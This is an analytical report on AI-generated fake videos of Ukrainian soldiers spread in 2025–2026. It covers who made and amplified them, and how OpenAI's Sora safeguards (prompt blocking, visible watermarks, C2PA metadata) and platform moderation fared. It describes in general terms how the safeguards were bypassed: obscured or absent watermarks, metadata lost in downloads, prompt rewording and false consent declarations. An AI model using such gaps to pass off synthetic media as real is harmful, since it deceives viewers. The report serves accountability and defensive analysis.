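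Espreso's *Russia deploys AI-generated Ukrainian soldiers to fake frontline 'collapse'* (2025) relays another warning, from 17 November, about videos of soldiers complaining of irresponsible commanders. The CCD listed flickering faces, unnatural shadows, strange lip movements and monotonous speech as signs of AI, and had confirmed its use with special software. On 19 December, RBC-Ukraine's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated videos of Ukrainian soldiers on TikTok* (2025) reported another wave of videos, with talk of collapsing defences and chaos in the units. A month later, Kohanets's *Ukraine Warns AI Fake "Soldier Videos" Flood Social Media* described videos about shortages of food and equipment.

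The CCD also objected to comic Sora videos in which Ukrainian soldiers hand draft notices to infants or check the papers of pregnant women, as described in Detector Media's *AI-generated videos as a tool to discredit mobilization in Ukraine*. These videos seem less like attempts to deceive, since hardly anyone would believe that a baby had been given a draft notice.

The CCD was right that the soldiers were fake, but its evidence about who made the videos is much weaker. Flickering faces and detector results show that AI generated a video, but not who ordered it. Press reports on the November statement mention "signs" of a network without naming the accounts or describing the signs. The CCD is also part of a government at war with the country it accuses, which doesn't make it wrong but is a reason to want the data.

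Other commentators focused on motive. Anton Kuchukhidze, a Ukrainian political scientist, and Donald Jensen, a former American diplomat, told the Kyiv Independent that such videos serve Moscow by weakening morale, setting Ukrainians against their leaders and discouraging allies. Christopher Nehring, a disinformation researcher, told AFP that the videos were classic "cognitive warfare", aimed at Ukraine's will to resist and at the Russian public. These arguments are plausible, but a video can serve the Kremlin's interests even if the Kremlin did not commission it, and none of the three traced a clip to its maker.

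### Doubts about coordination

In January 2026, AFP published an investigation for GADMO covering more than 70 accounts that shared AI-generated videos and images of soldiers in German, French, Polish and Slovak. AFP described the videos as apparently tailored for a deliberate campaign, but the specialists it interviewed about their origin were more cautious.

Pablo Maristany de las Casas of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, said that mainly pro-Russian or sympathetic accounts had shared the videos, in many languages and places. He said the accounts did "not necessarily show signs of coordinated activity" and that the videos' creators had carefully erased their tracks.

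Alice Lee of NewsGuard did not rule out coordination. She thought the videos were remarkably similar across platforms and languages and clearly meant to discredit the Ukrainian army, but acknowledged there was no clear evidence of an organised effort. She also said individual users might be trying to earn money from TikTok videos, since such content draws a lot of traffic. In December, NBC News reported that the makers were unknown.

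The similarity Lee noticed is weak evidence of a common author. People copy viral videos, and the same generator will produce similar videos from similar prompts. Posts of the crying-conscript clip in different languages were often the same video with new subtitles.

The CCD and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue may also disagree less than it seems. The CCD's November statement was about TikTok accounts that spread surrender clips. Maristany de las Casas was speaking two months later about soldier videos in general, after they had spread across several platforms. A small group could have coordinated its posts on TikTok while many other people shared videos elsewhere without coordinating.

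### Makers and amplifiers

There is much better evidence about who spread the videos than about who made them. AFP found soldier clips on Rezident, a Telegram channel that has "ua" in its handle and claims to have inside information from the Ukrainian government. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, listed Rezident in 2022 as a pseudo-Ukrainian channel working in Russia's interests. In January 2026 the analysis firm OpenMinds placed it in a group of channels reportedly linked to the 85th centre of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. OpenMinds also found that these channels have few connections to real Ukrainian Telegram networks and now mostly present Russians with a fake Ukrainian opposition.

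So a channel with reported ties to Russian military intelligence passed such videos on. It could have found them on TikTok like everyone else.

Some AI-generated videos of deserters bore the name of another account, @muslim9090_ on TikTok, whose display name was "Orc from Kharkov". "Orc" is a Ukrainian insult for Russian soldiers, and "Kharkov" is the Russian name for Kharkiv. Anna Malpas, an AFP reporter, considered it very unlikely that the owner lived in Kharkiv, because Ukrainian authorities search for saboteurs and such a profile would be extremely risky. AFP also noted that Muslim is a common first name in the North Caucasus, a region of Russia. However, a username is poor evidence of location, and the profile may have been a joke.

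The use of Sora 2 does not help locate the makers either. OpenAI had not officially launched it in Europe, but AFP noted that many people there got access through technical workarounds.

The account @fantomoko, the source of the crying-conscript clip, looks somewhat more like the work of a prankster or someone seeking views than of a state agency, but the evidence is too thin for much confidence. The account also posted men with Russian flag patches. Myth Detector's description leaves it unclear whether these men wept too, but if they did, an operation devoted to demoralising Ukraine would have had little obvious use for them. Someone who wanted views could have tried both armies to see which did better. The choice of faces also suggests a person who knew Russian-language streaming celebrities and perhaps found it funny to put them in uniform. On the other hand, using Gubanov's face embarrassed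 an opponent of Putin, and a propagandist could have posted a few Russian soldiers as cover or while experimenting.

A later case makes it more plausible that the videos were made without an order from Moscow. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) examined a different kind of fake, AI-altered footage that exaggerates Russian territorial gains, and judged that it appeared to be a grassroots effort involving several Russian military bloggers.

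Such videos came from both sides. AFP found TikTok clips, many with signs of AI, in which supposed Russian soldiers complained about their equipment or questioned the point of their deployment. By April 2026, the genre had grown well beyond the November videos. Euronews (2026) reported that Sensity had found more than 1,000 similar clips about Ukrainian troops and selected 60 as a core set. Some mixed real footage with AI-generated elements, which makes them harder to expose than a fully generated video from an account that posts many like it.

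## November 2025 to December 2026: OpenAI's safeguards, the platforms' response and the end of Sora

OpenAI could limit the harm from a fake soldier video by refusing to make it, or by marking it so that viewers and platforms would later recognise it as AI-generated. Neither safeguard worked well in November 2025, though for different reasons.

### Blocking

NBC News reporters used Sora to make videos much like the ones they were investigating. The soldiers in them cried, said they had been forced into the military, or surrendered with raised arms and white flags behind them. NBC did not report how many attempts this took or how often Sora refused, so the test gives no failure rate. But the clips the reporters imitated were already circulating, so OpenAI had either not tried to block such scenes by then or had not succeeded.

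It is unclear whether the scenes broke any rule that a filter could apply. OpenAI told NBC that it permits "cinematic action" but bans graphic violence, extremist material and deception. A video of a weeping soldier is not graphic, and it becomes deceptive only later, when someone posts it as news.

OpenAI could still have written a narrower rule, for example one against realistic phone-style footage of soldiers in a current war surrendering or begging for their lives. Such a rule would have blocked some legitimate scenes by film-makers and satirists, and some users would have evaded it by rewording their prompts. But it would have covered most of the November videos, and OpenAI could have applied it without judging anyone's intentions.

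The ban on graphic violence is easier to apply, because a killing can be recognized from the video alone, whatever the caption. Even so, NBC found a clip with the Sora watermark that appeared to show a Ukrainian soldier being shot in the head at the front. In OpenAI's tests before the release, the check on finished videos missed about one in 20 violent or gory scenes, so a single clip is consistent with the published figure.

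OpenAI also told NBC that its systems block forbidden content "before it reaches the Sora Feed", the stream of videos inside its own app. This was of little use against the soldier videos, which reached their audience on TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and X after somebody had copied them from Sora.

### The visible watermark

The watermark mostly helped people who were already suspicious, such as Malashenko, who used it to identify the surrender clips. At least half of NBC's 21 videos had it, but the share among all the soldier videos was probably lower, because reporters can more easily recognise and collect clips with a logo.

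The watermark helped ordinary viewers less, and Myth Detector found some who believed videos that still carried it. Rubinson and Chomnalez observed that it informs only viewers who know what it means. Few people outside a handful of countries had much chance to learn. *Sora UK 2026* (Gray, 2026) reports that by the end of November the Sora 2 app had expanded from the United States and Canada only to Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam. A Facebook user in Georgia could easily have mistaken "Sora" for the username of whoever filmed the scene.

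NBC saw some videos in which the watermark was obscured, which was noticeable only on close inspection, and others in which text covered it. The crying-conscript clip, the most shared of the videos, had no watermark.

People who have learned to look for a logo may wrongly conclude that a video without one is real. Nobody measured this effect among viewers of the soldier videos. X's chatbot Grok made a related mistake when it cited the TikTok watermark on the crying-conscript clip as a reason to trust the clip.

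### C2PA metadata

C2PA metadata, the signed record of origin in a video's file, was supposed to back up the logo. Software that reads the record can also detect whether anyone has changed the video since. But a file without the record may be a real recording, a video from a generator that does not use C2PA, or a Sora video that has lost it.

OpenAI said at launch, and again in March 2026, that all Sora videos contained this metadata. One user's test contradicts that claim. The user checked videos downloaded from the Sora 2 website with two official tools, one on the web and one for the command line. Neither tool found a record in a video with the visible watermark, but a video downloaded without the watermark, an option for subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan, did contain one.

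If this was Sora's normal behaviour, most users' downloads had no metadata, and covering a clip's logo removed the last mark of its origin. But one person ran the test once, only on the website, and OpenAI may have changed the system afterwards. The result is a good reason to doubt the word "all", but it doesn't establish what happened to the soldier videos.

Even a C2PA record in every file would probably not have changed much. Social networks usually convert uploaded videos, which can remove the record. If it survives, the platform still has to read it and display a label, because hardly anyone scrolling through TikTok will save a clip and open it in special software. Somebody had also joined two pieces to make the crying-conscript clip, and many people had passed it on before it reached most of its viewers. No fact-checker appears to have identified any of the soldier videos from C2PA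 metadata.

### What OpenAI found

OpenAI's internal search tools should have been able to do better, since they compare images and sounds and do not need a logo. The public cannot judge how well they worked here. OpenAI told AFP in November that it had investigated the videos but gave no details. When NBC asked about Sora's role in misleading videos of war zones, the company answered only in general terms, saying that its investigators dismantle influence operations.

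It also publishes reports on operations it has disrupted. Those of February, June and August 2026 do not mention the soldier videos:

- OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, describes seven cases. One concerns ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. A user in that group had made Sora videos, but to promote the Rybar brand.
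- OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), from June, covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China.
- OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), from August, concerns a supposed think tank with an index that ranked countries by "sovereignty" and flattered Russia. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write social media posts.

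A fourth report, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, describes an Iranian operation and a Russian one. The Russian operation mainly sought to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, partly with fake leaked documents, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Spanish-speaking Latin Americans were also an important audience for the crying-conscript clip, but this overlap is not evidence that the same people were behind both.

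Little can be inferred from what the first three reports leave out, because they present selected cases and draw most of their evidence from what people typed into ChatGPT. Also, if a lone prankster made the clip, it would not belong in a report on influence operations. Still, the Rybar case shows that OpenAI could sometimes connect a Sora user to a Russian network and was willing to say so publicly.

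The February report also describes a Rybar-linked user who generated seven posts with one prompt. Six of them appeared on X under different accounts, with views ranging from 57 to more than 150,000. OpenAI concluded that the accounts' follower counts probably affected reach more than the use of AI did. That fits the crying-conscript clip on X, where a few posts drew a large part of the audience, but it explains less about TikTok, where similar clips from a single account had very different view counts.

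### TikTok, YouTube, X and Facebook

All 21 videos in NBC's set appeared on TikTok or YouTube Shorts. Both companies prohibit deceptive AI-generated content and provide labels for realistic AI footage.

TikTok appears to have removed the most videos. Every video in the set that NBC News could match to a TikTok username was no longer on the platform. A TikTok spokesperson told NBC that, as of June 2025, more than 99% of the rule-breaking content the company removed came down before anyone reported it, and more than 90% before anyone saw it.

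Those percentages are less reassuring than they sound. They predate Sora 2 and exclude any rule-breaking videos that TikTok missed. They also count videos, not views. If 900 of 1,000 removed videos had no views, the other 100 could still have drawn millions, as four clips from @fantomoko did.

YouTube removed one channel only after NBC flagged it. It decided that two other videos did not break its rules and left them up, labelled as AI-generated. Labelling is a reasonable response to a video that misleads mainly because people think it is real. But the label is part of YouTube's page, so it is lost when someone copies the video to another platform.

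X and Facebook did not answer NBC's questions. Reposts of the deleted TikTok videos remained on both, and NBC's report describes no removals by either company.

After @fantomoko disappeared, copies of its videos stayed up on X and Facebook, but doubtful viewers there could no longer look up the account's other fakes and had to rely on screenshots that journalists had saved. Taking the account down was still right, since it was gaining views quickly. The platform could have preserved some of the evidence by leaving a public notice that the account had posted AI-generated videos.

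### The end of Sora

On 23 March 2026, OpenAI published a new account of its safeguards, OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). Some of the promises were weaker than those it had made six months earlier:

| Safeguard | At launch, September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible watermark | On all outputs | On "many outputs", and always on shared videos made from photos of people |
| C2PA metadata | In all videos | In all videos |
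| Photos of real people | Restrictions on uploading images of photorealistic people | Users could upload them after declaring that they had the consent of the people shown |
| Internal search tools | Could trace videos to Sora "with high accuracy" | The same |

OpenAI's statement on watermarks is inconsistent. OpenAI wrote that every Sora video had both visible and invisible signs of its origin, but then wrote that many had a visible watermark. It named no other visible sign. The second claim fits reports from October 2025 that some Pro subscribers could download videos without the visible watermark.

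The change to photo uploads matters more for people like Aleksei Gubanov, the exiled streamer whose face appeared in the soldier videos. OpenAI said it applied especially strict filters to videos made from photos of people. But someone willing to use a stranger's face in a fake video of a Ukrainian soldier would presumably also be willing to falsely declare that the stranger had consented.

The next day, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. The reported reasons were commercial. Sora used a great deal of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company wanted to move resources to more profitable investments. The research team turned to simulating the physical world for robotics. Nothing in these accounts suggests that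 the soldier videos, or misuse generally, played a part.

The closure took six months. The app and website shut down on 26 April, and Microsoft dropped Sora from its 365 Copilot assistant in late June. Developers could still use the models through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies build them into their own products. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retired products, gave 24 September as the end date for Sora access through the API and named no replacement. Gray confirmed in October that access had ended that day.

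The closure may also destroy evidence. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says the company will permanently delete users' Sora data after any final export period. Users could still export videos in October 2026, so the deletion had apparently not yet happened. If OpenAI does not keep a separate record of its investigation, deletion could remove the most direct way to find out which account, if any, generated the crying-conscript clip.

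The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported on 12 October that OpenAI had a plan to bring Sora back. In November, OpenAI's launch page for Sora 2 still described the product as no longer available.

### The later videos

Fake soldier videos did not depend on Sora. Kohanets reported that the Center for Countering Disinformation was already describing a "continuing wave" of them on 19 January 2026.

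Sensity's collection, published four days before the Sora app closed, shows how the stories had developed. In one video, a soldier pans his camera along a trench full of dead and wounded men. In another, a soldier refuses to serve under the army's leaders. A third, made with face-swapping software, shows men saying they have heard nothing from their command. Many of the videos present leaving one's post as the only way out of the war. After such stories spread on social media, pro-Russian military bloggers and the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin news sites, repeat them.

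Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien describe only the core set of 60 videos as manipulated with AI, so Sensity's total of more than 1,000 is not a count of proven fakes. They do not break the collection down by generator, so the total does not show how much of the material came from Sora.

Nobody could make new videos in the Sora app after it closed in April, but anyone who had saved an old one could still post it. The crying-conscript clip was back on X in late August. Gray also found six other video generators that accepted new users from Britain in October 2026, including Google's Gemini and the Chinese services Kling and Hailuo.

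By September 2026, some Russian sources were also supporting false claims of captured territory with AI-altered battlefield footage, which the Institute for the Study of War examined. Like the surrender clips of November 2025, these videos gave the impression that the Ukrainian front was collapsing, but they did so without invented soldiers.
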